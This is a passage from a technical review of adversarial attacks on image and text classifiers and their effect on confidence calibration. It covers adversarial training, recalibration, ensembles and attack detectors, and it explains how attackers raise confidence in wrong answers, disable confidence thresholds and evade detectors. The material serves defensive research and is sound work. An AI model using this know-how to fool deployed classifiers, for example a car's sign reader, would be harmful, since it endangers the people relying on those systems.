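| Training images | Average confidence on unaltered signs (100% right) | Average confidence on altered signs (70% right) |
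|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Half unaltered, half altered | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Altered only | 0.86 | 0.70 |

After adversarial training, this classifier is perfectly calibrated when an attacker alters every sign, but it is underconfident by 14 percentage points on unaltered signs. Choosing the mix of training images means assuming a value for $\alpha$, the attacker's share of the inputs, and that share can't be measured from a test set.

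The lower confidence can still be useful. A confidence threshold of 0.80 would let the car act on unaltered clear signs, which now have a confidence of 0.93, and reject all altered signs, which have a confidence of 0.70. With its old threshold of 0.95, the car would never act. But the new threshold works only against the attacker assumed in training, who can lower scores by 2. An attacker who can lower them by 4 can make the car misread faint signs with a confidence of 0.93.

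Unlike the training in the example, real adversarial training also changes the features the network relies on, so the same alteration moves the logits less.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, replace the worst-case attacker with a probability distribution over possible alterations. Standard adversarial training is then the limiting case in which the distribution puts all its probability on one attack and the network has a single set of weights. They report that training against a distribution of attacks can also protect against kinds of attack not used in training.

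### Less overconfident, but not always better calibrated

Studies of adversarial training report at least four different things under the name of calibration:

- the calibration error on clean inputs
- the error on inputs that an attacker has altered to change the label
- the error on inputs altered to change the confidence but not the label
- the rise in error from clean inputs to attacked ones

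A network can be well calibrated on one kind of input and badly calibrated on another. In the example, adversarial training raises the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean inputs from nearly 0 to 0.14, and lowers the ECE under a label-changing attack from about 0.30 to 0.

The most favourable findings come from Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They took 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and compared them with networks of the same design that had ordinary training. They define overconfidence $o$ as the average confidence of wrong answers, and underconfidence $u$ as the average shortfall from 1 among right answers. If $e$ is the error rate, these are related by

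$$o\,e - u\,(1-e) = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident in this sense, on clean images as well as attacked ones. But $o$ measures confidence only on wrong answers, so it also falls when a network becomes less confident about everything. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.80 when wrong. Its average confidence is 3.5 points above its accuracy. After adversarial training, it is right 80% of the time, with average confidences of 0.65 when right and 0.45 when wrong. $o$ has dropped from 0.80 to 0.45, but the average confidence is now 19 points below the accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

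Their table of calibration errors appears to contradict this, but its figures are not comparable with other studies' ECEs. It gives a mean clean ECE of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. By the usual definition, a network that is right about 95% of the time with a confidence near 1 has an ECE of about 0.05. The paper's general formula also covers versions that emphasise the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. One of those might explain the 0.67, but the paper doesn't specify which version it used.

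The paper's results on ranking are more useful for a system with a threshold. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Square Attack is the random search that changes squares of pixels.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
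| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

Under PGD, the ordinary networks are usually more confident when they are wrong, so a stricter confidence threshold would make matters worse. Adversarial training reverses this pattern but slightly worsens the ranking on clean images. Part of the benefit can come from the network's design. An adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 with a different downsampling method scored 0.890 on clean images and 0.983 under PGD.

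The advantage may be narrower than the table suggests. Averaged over all the networks, confidence separated correct predictions on clean images from errors caused by Square Attack about equally well in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarial training overfits to the gradient-based attacks it uses. Adversarially trained networks generally did better on images with natural corruptions, but worse when the corruption altered the colours, as fog and changes in brightness or contrast do.

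### When the attacker keeps the label

Emde and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training under calibration attacks, which leave the predicted label as it was. Their attacks all solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; \eta\, J(x+\delta,\, \omega) \quad\text{with}\quad \hat y(x+\delta) = \hat y(x),$$

where $\omega$ is either the true label or the predicted one. With $\eta = 1$ the attacker lowers the probability of that label, and with $\eta = -1$ they raise it, which gives four variants. On right answers the two labels coincide, so the choice of $\omega$ matters only for mistakes. Lowering the true label's probability usually makes a wrong answer more confident, while lowering the predicted label's probability makes it less confident.

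The study used a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255. The table gives calibration error as a percentage, calculated using bins with equal numbers of predictions.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
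| Raise the true label | 2.49 | 21.84 | 1.06 | 7.36 |
| Lower the true label | 18.79 | 23.51 | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raise the predicted label | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |
| Lower the predicted label | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |

Adversarial training made the error on clean inputs much higher on both datasets, but attacks then increased it far less. On ImageNet, the worst attack raised the ordinary network's error by 43.5 points, to 47.23%, and the adversarially trained network's by 4.5 points, to 13.54%.

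On CIFAR-10, attacks raise the calibration error of the adversarially trained network by 4.9 points, against 15.7 for the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained network is worse calibrated both with and without an attack. Its error before any attack is 20.69%, higher than the 18.79% that the ordinary network reaches under the worst attack in the table. Comparing only the rises would therefore favor the worse-calibrated network. The attacks exceeded the budget of 3/255 used in training, but that can't explain the error before any attack.

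The adversarially trained networks seem to be underconfident, as in the example with the signs. Raising the confidence of every answer lowers their calibration error from 20.69% to 11.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.03% to 0.91% on ImageNet. This also explains why the attack that harms them most is one that lowers the confidence of every answer, which requires no labels. The attack that most harms ordinary networks lowers the true label's probability, so the attacker has to know that label.

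An error of 0.91% doesn't mean a confidence threshold would catch the mistakes, because the attacker has also made the wrong answers more confident, as in the overconfidence attacks described earlier.

Adversarial training lowers confidence, which explains both sets of findings. Mistakes become less confident, which Grabinski and colleagues measured, and calibration error on clean inputs rises when correct predictions are already underconfident, which Emde and colleagues measured.

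However, adversarial training does not always worsen calibration on clean inputs. Obadinma and colleagues ran their maximum miscalibration attack, which lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, on networks they had adversarially trained with PGD.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary: ECE, clean | Ordinary: ECE, attacked | Adversarial: ECE, clean | Adversarial: ECE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
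| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| CIFAR-100, Vision Transformer | 0.064 | 0.616 | 0.066 | 0.519 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | 0.035 | 0.397 | 0.038 | 0.079 |
| Caltech-101, Vision Transformer | 0.137 | 0.415 | 0.132 | 0.229 |
| Road signs, ResNet-50 | 0.019 | 0.419 | 0.017 | 0.160 |

(Caltech-101 is a collection of photographs of everyday objects. For the Vision Transformer on road signs, adversarial training lowered the attacked ECE from 0.519 to 0.320.)

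Here adversarial training left the clean ECE almost unchanged, and its main drawback was lower accuracy. The ResNet-50 fell from 88.1% to 79.0% on CIFAR-100, but only from 97.2% to 96.2% on road signs. Protection against the attack was nearly complete for the ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, while on CIFAR-100 the attack still raised the ECE to twelve times its clean value. This difference could not be predicted from the clean ECE, which was under 0.04 for both networks.

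Obadinma and colleagues also tested three CIFAR-100 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. The networks' ECEs rose under attack from 0.137 to 0.248, from 0.190 to 0.209 and from 0.185 to 0.214. These rises are much smaller than those of the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks in the table, but the leaderboard networks were already badly calibrated before the attack, and Obadinma and colleagues consider them unsuitable for tasks that depend on calibration. A network chosen for its accuracy under attack may therefore still have unusable confidences, even if its ECE rises only slightly.

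### Whether temperature scaling repairs the clean error

Temperature scaling with a temperature below 1 makes a network more confident. If an adversarially trained network is underconfident by a similar amount on most inputs, this should remove much of its calibration error on clean inputs. In the ImageNet result of Emde and colleagues, raising every confidence removed nine tenths of the error, but this is only indirect evidence because their attack adjusted each image separately. Obadinma and colleagues tested temperature scaling only on ordinarily trained networks.

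Temperature scaling that works on clean inputs can worsen calibration on attacked ones. In the two-sign example, a temperature of one third raises the average confidence on unaltered signs from 0.86 to 0.98, and the clean ECE drops from 0.14 to 0.02. But it also raises the confidence on altered signs from 0.70 to 0.93, while the classifier still classifies only 70% of them correctly, so the ECE under attack rises from 0 to 0.23. With a temperature of one quarter, the confidence on altered signs reaches 0.97, and a car with a threshold of 0.95 would act on all of them.

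A single temperature can't fit both clean and attacked images, so fitting it on clean images again assumes that nobody attacks. The damage depends on how engineers set the confidence threshold. Temperature scaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence in this two-class example, so choosing a new threshold from labelled data would leave the set of accepted signs the same, while keeping the threshold fixed at 0.95 would change it.

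### Easily attacked inputs and adaptive label smoothing

Adversarial robustness and calibration are also connected at the level of individual images. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest L2 change to each test image that made an ordinary network change its prediction. They sorted the images by this distance into ten equal-sized groups and calculated accuracy, confidence and ECE for each group on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

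The images that were easiest to attack generally had the worst calibration. Accuracy and confidence both increased with the size of the change needed to alter the prediction. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, most of all for the easiest images to attack, while the ECE was close to zero for the hardest. On ImageNet, however, the most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

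A plausible reason for the pattern is that easily attacked images lie close to the decision boundary, where a network's confidence should be low but is often high in modern networks. The network's probabilities on these images also varied more when the researchers retrained it from scratch.

The finding concerns clean test images, so it doesn't show that adversarial training improves calibration. It suggests lowering confidence only on images that are easily attacked. A method that lowers confidence on every image will also make the classifier underconfident in its correct answers.

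Qin and colleagues built a training method on this idea, using label smoothing. Ordinary training asks the network to give the true label a probability of 1. Label smoothing asks for slightly less and shares the remainder among all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

Here $p$ is the original target and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of smoothing, not a perturbation budget. The adaptive version sorts the training and validation images into groups by how easily an attack changes their labels, and gives each group its own target. After each pass through the data, it updates the target $\tilde p_r$ for the true label in group $r$ according to the calibration of the matching validation group:

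$$\tilde p_r \leftarrow \tilde p_r - a\,\bigl(\text{confidence}_r - \text{accuracy}_r\bigr).$$

Suppose the network averages 0.90 confidence on the most easily attacked validation images but gets only 70% of them right. With a step size $a$ of 0.5, that group's target for the correct label drops from 1 to 0.90. With ten classes, this corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.11$, and each wrong label gets a target of 0.011. A group in which confidence already matches accuracy keeps its target.

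The method sorts training images by how much each must be altered to change its predicted label. It doesn't use confidence because a network is close to 100% confident on nearly all of them by the end of training. That amount still varies between images, and engineers can calculate it once, on an ordinary network of the same design. Qin and colleagues report better calibration than with earlier forms of label smoothing, especially on shifted data. But the network never trains on altered images, so there is little reason to expect the method to stop an attacker.

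### Extreme confidence that looks like robustness

A defence can also appear to work because it has ruined the network's calibration. Raina, Tan and colleagues found this in text classifiers (*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, 2024). An attacker changes words or letters in a text and uses the resulting shift in the classifier's probabilities to choose the next change. If the classifier's confidence is always close to 1, the probabilities barely shift, so the attacker has little information for choosing that change.

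Under a softmax, confidence becomes less sensitive to the logit as it approaches 1. With two classes, the confidence $p$ changes with the logit at a rate of $p(1-p)$. This rate is 0.029 at a confidence of 0.97 and 0.0003 at 0.9997, about a hundred times smaller. At the higher confidence, the attacker's search gets almost no signal, even though the same altered texts would still fool the classifier.

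Experiments on film reviews with the language model DeBERTa demonstrated this, using Textfooler, an attack that replaces words. The first experiment only lowered the temperature of an ordinary classifier, which can't change its predicted labels. The second tested Danskin Descent Direction, a form of adversarial training in which a step that normalises the gradients happens to make the network extremely confident.

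| Classifier | Average confidence, clean | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under Textfooler | The same, after correcting the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 89.0% | 17.8% | – |
| Ordinary, with lowered temperature | 99.98% | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Danskin Descent Direction | 99.97% | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 97.6% | 88.2% | 19.9% | – |

For the last column, the attacker fits a new temperature on ordinary labelled texts, attacks the rescaled copy, and submits the resulting texts to the original classifier. Nearly all of the apparent robustness disappears. Extreme underconfidence can also hide weaknesses, though less effectively. In that case, the attacker has to search for the temperature that makes the attack most damaging.

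A classifier like this is particularly bad for a system with a confidence threshold. Under another word-replacing attack, the Danskin-trained classifier's confidence on altered reviews averaged 99.91%, so a threshold of 0.95 would stop at most 2% of them. The ordinary classifier's confidence averaged 86%. Danskin training made the classifier look three times as robust, but it removed the low-confidence signal that a fallback needs.

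Raina and colleagues recommend correcting the temperature in every robustness test. This seems equally sensible for tests of calibration attacks, because a gradient-based attack on confidence has the same problem when the confidence barely moves. They also found that using a high temperature during training, rather than afterwards, gives some real protection, because the network has to push its logits further apart to compensate. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy under Textfooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, even after the correction, while clean accuracy fell by one point.

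### Training the confidence directly

Standard adversarial training teaches the network to give altered images their true labels, and any change in confidence is a side effect. In 2020 Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which deliberately lowers confidence on altered images. As Grabinski and colleagues describe it, the network learns to give full probability to the true label on clean images and equal probability to every class on altered ones. A confidence threshold can then reject the altered images, whatever their labels.

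If an attack makes most answers wrong, low confidence is also the calibrated response. But a network trained to give altered images low confidence does so even when it classifies them correctly. Someone who wants cars to slow down at a junction would not need an attack designed to disrupt calibration, because altered images would already lower the network's confidence and trigger the fallback.

The protection against confident mistakes depends on whether confidence stays low for every alteration within the budget. Training covers only the alterations that its own attack finds. A fair test needs an attacker who searches for the most confident wrong answer, starts from many points, and tries methods that don't use gradients. The findings of Raina and colleagues give a particular reason to include those methods, because a network with nearly equal probabilities around each training image gives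 gradient-based attacks very little gradient to follow.

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, describe a related method by Chen and colleagues, which adds an entropy term to the training loss to limit confidence on altered images. They object that both methods deal with overconfidence and neglect underconfidence. Their own method, inverse adversarial training, looks for altered images that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence, and trains it to give them their true labels. To find such images, the attacker minimises

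$$-\log p_y \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k .$$

The first term pushes probability toward the true label $y$, and the second pushes it toward an even spread over the $K$ classes. At the minimum, the true label has probability $(1+\lambda/K)/(1+\lambda)$ and every other label has $(\lambda/K)/(1+\lambda)$. With ten classes and $\lambda = 5$, these are 0.25 and 0.083. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the confidence further but also shrinks the true label's lead over each other label, which is $1/(1+\lambda)$, so more attacks cause misclassification.

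Cheng and colleagues claim that combining this with standard adversarial training makes a network both robust and well calibrated. The evidence is limited so far. The paper is an unfinished draft with empty comparison tables, and overconfidence is negative in its formula for miscalibration but positive in its text.

Obadinma and colleagues tested a similar idea more fully by training networks on both underconfident and overconfident images from their own calibration attacks, which leave the predicted label unchanged. This preserved more accuracy than standard adversarial training but gave less protection. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 84.2% versus 79.0% with standard adversarial training, and the ECE under attack was 0.504 versus 0.431. On road signs, the attacked ECE was 0.324, about twice the 0.160 with standard adversarial training. The weaker protection may be partly because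 the training images came from the gradient version of the attack, while the test used the random search version.

The two approaches also have opposite goals for altered images. The method from Stutz and colleagues is meant to produce low confidence in case the answer is wrong, while inverse training is meant to produce high confidence in case it is right. To meet both goals, a network would have to distinguish its right answers on altered images from its wrong ones. The two-sign classifier can't, because it gives an altered clear sign and an altered faint one the same confidence, 0.70, but classifies only the clear one correctly.

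## Recalibration, ensembles and attack detectors as defences

Adversarial training takes much longer than ordinary training and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Many engineers therefore prefer defences that work with networks they have already trained, such as adjusting the confidences, averaging the predictions of several networks, or adding a detector for altered images.

### Recalibrating the output

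Temperature scaling is a fixed map from logits to confidence, with a constant fitted to clean labelled images. It can't undo an attack because it has no information about the original image.

Suppose the car reads two signs at confidence 0.60. One is faint, and the classifier reads 60% of such signs correctly. The other is a clear stop sign that the classifier read at 0.99 until somebody altered it. A recalibration map that uses only the confidence must give both signs the same new value. If faint and attacked signs are equally common and the classifier gets all the attacked ones right, the calibrated value is 0.80, which is too high for the faint signs and too low for the attacked ones. The calibrated value depends on the share of signs that are attacked, which nobody knows in advance.

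Obadinma and colleagues tested several methods of this kind on ResNet-50 networks, using their maximum miscalibration attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: ECE, clean | CIFAR-100: ECE, attacked | Caltech-101: ECE, attacked | Road signs: ECE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Temperature chosen per image | 0.068 | 0.617 | 0.319 | 0.468 |
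| Splines | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| Misleading scores | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but made it slightly worse under attack. This is probably because the network was overconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature lowered its confidence. The attack had already lowered confidence in the right answers, which make up 88% of all answers.

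The per-image version is meant to handle both attacks that lower confidence and attacks that raise it by using more information than the confidence alone. Engineers find one temperature for clean images and one for each type of attack. A small model then uses the network's internal features to predict the best temperature for each new image. The method brought little benefit because the small model often misidentified the attack.

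Splines replace the single temperature with a flexible curve that maps confidence to accuracy. They gave the worst result under attack on CIFAR-100 but did well on the other two datasets. A very accurate classifier is often right even when its confidence is low, so the fitted curve may have raised nearly all the confidences on those datasets. As compression scaling shows, raising them is enough to reduce the ECE.

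The "misleading scores" defence, published in 2022 as Adversarial Attack on Attackers, slightly changes the logits the system returns. This sends an attacker who searches by trial and error, keeping each change that improves the score, in the wrong direction. The defence worked well here because the test used that kind of search. But it leaves the network itself unchanged, so there is little reason to expect it to stop an attacker who has the weights or who prepares the images on another network.

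### Compression scaling and the threshold

Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling specifically for calibration attacks. An accurate classifier is usually confident, so an attacker increases its ECE mostly by lowering its confidence scores. Compression scaling raises them again by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 15 bins and mapping all of them into the top three or four.

With the top three bins, no confidence can be below 0.8. If the mapping is even, a confidence $p$ becomes

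$$p' = 0.8 + 0.2\,p,$$

so 0.50 becomes 0.90 and 0.75 becomes 0.95.

This caps the ECE whatever the attacker does. Confidence can now differ from correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) by at most 0.2 when the answer is right and by at most 1 when it is wrong. For a network with 88.1% accuracy, the ECE can't exceed $0.881 \times 0.2 + 0.119 \times 1 = 0.295$, compared with a limit of 0.991 without the map. The measured 0.218 is therefore weak evidence that the defence has recovered anything the attack destroyed. A system that returned 0.881 for every image would have an ECE of zero before and after the attack, but no confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

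Compression scaling makes a fixed confidence threshold less safe. With the even map, a threshold of 0.95 accepts every answer whose original confidence was at least 0.75. A sign misread with a confidence of 0.80 used to trigger the fallback, but the map raises that confidence to 0.96, so the car acts on it. Engineers could raise the threshold to 0.99, which corresponds to 0.95 on the old scale, but then the car would accept the same answers as before. The map can reduce unnecessary fallbacks when an attacker lowers confidences, but a lower threshold can do the same and lets through just as many mistakes.

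The researchers suggest that users can still reject a fixed percentage of images, choosing those with the lowest confidence. This works if wrong answers still have some of the lowest confidence scores. The researchers expect many of them to, because raising confidence usually takes more attempts than lowering it, although they concede that a long enough attack could overcome this. However, their maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of right answers towards a tie between two classes, so if it succeeded, most of the rejected images would be ones the classifier had got right.

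### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the class probabilities of several separately trained networks, which makes it harder for an attacker to cause a confident misclassification. With five networks and a confidence threshold of 0.95, the five probabilities for the wrong label must add up to at least 4.75. None can exceed 1, so each network must give the wrong label at least 0.75, even if the other four give it 1.

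The same arithmetic makes the fallback easier to trigger. If one network's probability for the right label drops below 0.75, the average falls below 0.95 even if the other four give that label a probability of 1.

Galil and El-Yaniv used their method for reversing the order of right and wrong answers to attack an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks. They also used it on Monte Carlo dropout, which produces several predictions with less computation than an ensemble. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this in use, running the same image through the network many times and calculating uncertainty from the averaged predictions.

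The table gives the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all coverage levels. In these tests the attackers had no access to the target and computed their changes on other networks.

| System | Random ordering | No attack | Change of 0.005 per pixel | Change of 0.05 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| Five ResNet50s, attack computed on ResNet50s | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% |
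| Five ResNet50s, attack computed on other designs | 22.4% | 6.4% | 18.2% | 29.1% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout with 30 passes | 28.2% | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| VGG16, softmax | 26.5% | 8.1% | 20.8% | 29.8% |
| VGG16, dropout with 30 passes | 26.8% | 8.6% | 18.9% | 26.1% |

The ensemble resists the attack better than a single network, especially if the attacker has to guess its design, but the larger change still leaves its confidences worse than a random ordering. With white-box access and a change of 0.005, the average error rate rose about eightfold. An increase of that size would put the five-network ensemble at roughly 51%, close to the worst possible 56%. Larger ensembles resisted the attack better than smaller ones.

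Dropout helped only slightly, and 30 passes were no better than 10. All the passes use the same trained weights, so an alteration that misleads the full network probably misleads most of its thinned versions too. In the white-box tests with larger changes, attacking the ordinary softmax confidence with dropout switched off did more damage than attacking the dropout uncertainty, so an attacker may not need to know which uncertainty method a system uses.

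SelectiveNet's learned score for accepting answers was similarly vulnerable. Besides the network described earlier, the researchers tested a ResNet18 version that accepts 64.8% of CIFAR-10 images. The attack raised the error rate on accepted images from 0.12% to 7.96%. Accepted mistakes then made up about 5.2% of all images, which is nearly every mistake the network makes.

Ensembles of networks with different designs can also be vulnerable. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the predictions of a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, then attacked the ensemble with images prepared using only the Vision Transformer. The ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.091, and average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.708. A gradient-based version of the attack raised the ECE only to 0.048 but lowered average confidence further, to 0.637.

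The smaller ECE hides a large drop in accuracy. Accuracy can't differ from average confidence by more than the ECE, so the ensemble was at least 89% accurate before the attack and at most 69% accurate under the gradient version. Many of the ensemble's labels must have changed, because the attacker could check them only on the Vision Transformer. Calibration looked fairly good because accuracy and confidence fell together. For a car that falls back when confidence is below a threshold, this is less dangerous than confident mistakes, since much of the damage would be extra fallbacks.

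A Bayesian neural network extends averaging by using a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set. Its prediction is the average over many networks drawn from that distribution. Monte Carlo dropout is a common approximation to this, so the dropout results are indirect evidence that Bayesian averaging alone doesn't protect confidence. A fuller version might perform differently, because dropout varies the weights crudely. But an attacker who knows the distribution can also draw networks from it and search for an image to which most of them give the same wrong label.

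### Testing whether an answer survives small changes

Another approach is to alter the image slightly and see whether the answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a score based on six mild alterations: a rotation of two degrees, small changes in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. If $S$ is the share of alterations that leave the label unchanged and $D$ is the average change in confidence, the score is

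$$C = \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12 (1 - D).$$

On clean images, the consistency score was worse than ordinary confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kalita and Singh measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For networks with fixed features and a newly trained last layer, the AUC was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for confidence, and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

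They explain this through the margin, the gap between the two largest logits. For the label to change, another class's logit must gain at least that much on the leading one. Whether the label changes therefore depends on the original margin, which the network's ordinary output already contains, and on how far the alteration moves the logits. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUC of 0.515.

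An attack can make the original margin misleading, and in that case the consistency score did add information. The next table gives the AUC for separating clean images from images altered with PGD, averaged over 14 CIFAR-10 networks. An AUC above 0.5 means that clean images tend to score higher.

| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
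| Consistency | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The best of these scores uses the same six alterations but measures how far they move the network's internal features instead of its output.

The softmax figures are so far below 0.5 that a detector could flag unusually high confidence instead. At a budget of 8/255 this would give an AUC of 0.977, better than anything else in the table. That result applies only to a fixed attack, though, because an attacker could easily avoid detection by stopping as soon as the confidence passed the car's threshold.

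Kalita and Singh also considered an attacker who knows their score. This attacker tries to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the new label and confidence stable under the six alterations, with a weight $\lambda$ on stability.

| Budget | $\lambda$ | Attacks that change the label | AUC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
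| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With $\lambda = 5$, altered images look more stable than clean ones, but hardly any of them fool the classifier, so the very low AUC mostly reflects failed attacks. The result for $\lambda = 1$ and a budget of 8/255 is more worrying, because 86% of attacks still succeed and the detector is noticeably weaker. The researchers tested only this objective, on four networks, and do not claim that the score is robust.

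### Detectors and label-preserving attacks

Other detectors look for statistical traces of an alteration. Obadinma and colleagues tested three on their calibration attacks. One estimates how many dimensions the data have around an image in the network's internal features. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the class. The spectral detector looks for unusual frequencies in the image. For these detectors, the AUC is the probability that the detector rates an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one.

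| Attack and dataset | Detector | Ordinary attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, CIFAR-100 | Local dimension | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.639 |
| Random search, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.902 | 0.781 |
| Random search, CIFAR-100 | Spectral | 1.000 | 0.705 | 0.523 |
| Gradient, road signs | Local dimension | 0.957 | 0.888 | 0.946 |
| Gradient, road signs | Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.979 |
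| Gradient, road signs | Spectral | 0.994 | 0.948 | 0.990 |

On CIFAR-100, the spectral detector separates ordinary attacks perfectly but is almost useless against overconfidence attacks. Part of the reason is that many of the attacked images must have been nearly identical to the originals, since the search stops once confidence exceeds 0.99 and the median overconfidence attack needed only one query. The ordinary search also begins by altering the image in a way that tends to flip the label, a step the calibration version omits.

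Calibration attacks are not always hard to detect, though. All three detectors still worked well on the gradient attacks on road signs.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful detector, because altered images are usually rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean images. If 100 of 100,000 road signs are attacked, it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. A car that slows down as a fallback at every alarm will do so unnecessarily at one clean sign in twenty.

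### Attackers who know the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and broke all of them. For each detector, they wrote a new attack objective that rewarded both fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The detectors' designers had assumed that altered images differ inherently from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the supposed differences were properties of the attacks used in the tests, and that other attacks could avoid them.

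The earlier linear classifier, which takes 10,000 pixels, shows how this can work. An attacker could make it misread a stop sign with 95% confidence by changing each pixel by 0.0099. If the detector is also linear, each change to a pixel raises or lowers its alarm score. If, for half the pixels, the change that helps the attacker also lowers the alarm score, the attacker can alter only those pixels and double the size of each change to 0.0198. The alarm score then goes down, and each change is about 5 of the 255 steps in an image file, still within the usual budget of 8.

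The detector has made the attack harder but has not prevented it. If only a quarter of the pixels were safe to change, the attacker would need about 10 steps and would exceed the budget. A detector can therefore protect against small changes, but testing is needed to measure how much.

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists Carlini and Wagner's advice for later work. They found that randomness in a defence can force attackers to make larger changes, and that defences that work directly on pixel values are ineffective. They also asked researchers to report false alarms alongside detections.

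Recent papers often include an attacker who knows the detector:

- *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, uses four gradient attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector together.
- *USAD* (2026) detects attacks by comparing statistics of whole sets of images. Its attacker has full access to both the classifier and the detector and lowers the detection statistic directly.
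- *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that combine images and text, lets the attacker know the model and the detector's score. The attacker has to work without the particular clean images that the detector will use for comparison.

Such a test can still be too weak. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that an attack may fail only because it can't follow gradients through the defence, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. It recommends reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that readers can tell when a detector looks good only because the attack was weak.

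Evading an attack detector can also weaken the attack. *SpaNN* (2025) detects adversarial patches, which are small patterns placed in a scene to mislead an object detector. As the attacker put more weight on avoiding SpaNN, the patches lost their effect faster than SpaNN became worse at finding them. Kalita and Singh's consistency score showed a similar trade-off. In both cases the attacker used a fixed weight to combine the aims of misleading the model and evading detection, which may not be the best approach. An attack that first changes the label and then works on evading the attack detector, returning to the label only if it flips back, might achieve both aims more often.

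### Why robust detection is almost as hard as robust classification

Detecting an altered image is not much easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a system that robustly detects attacks up to a distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that is similarly robust, without a detector, up to $\epsilon/2$.

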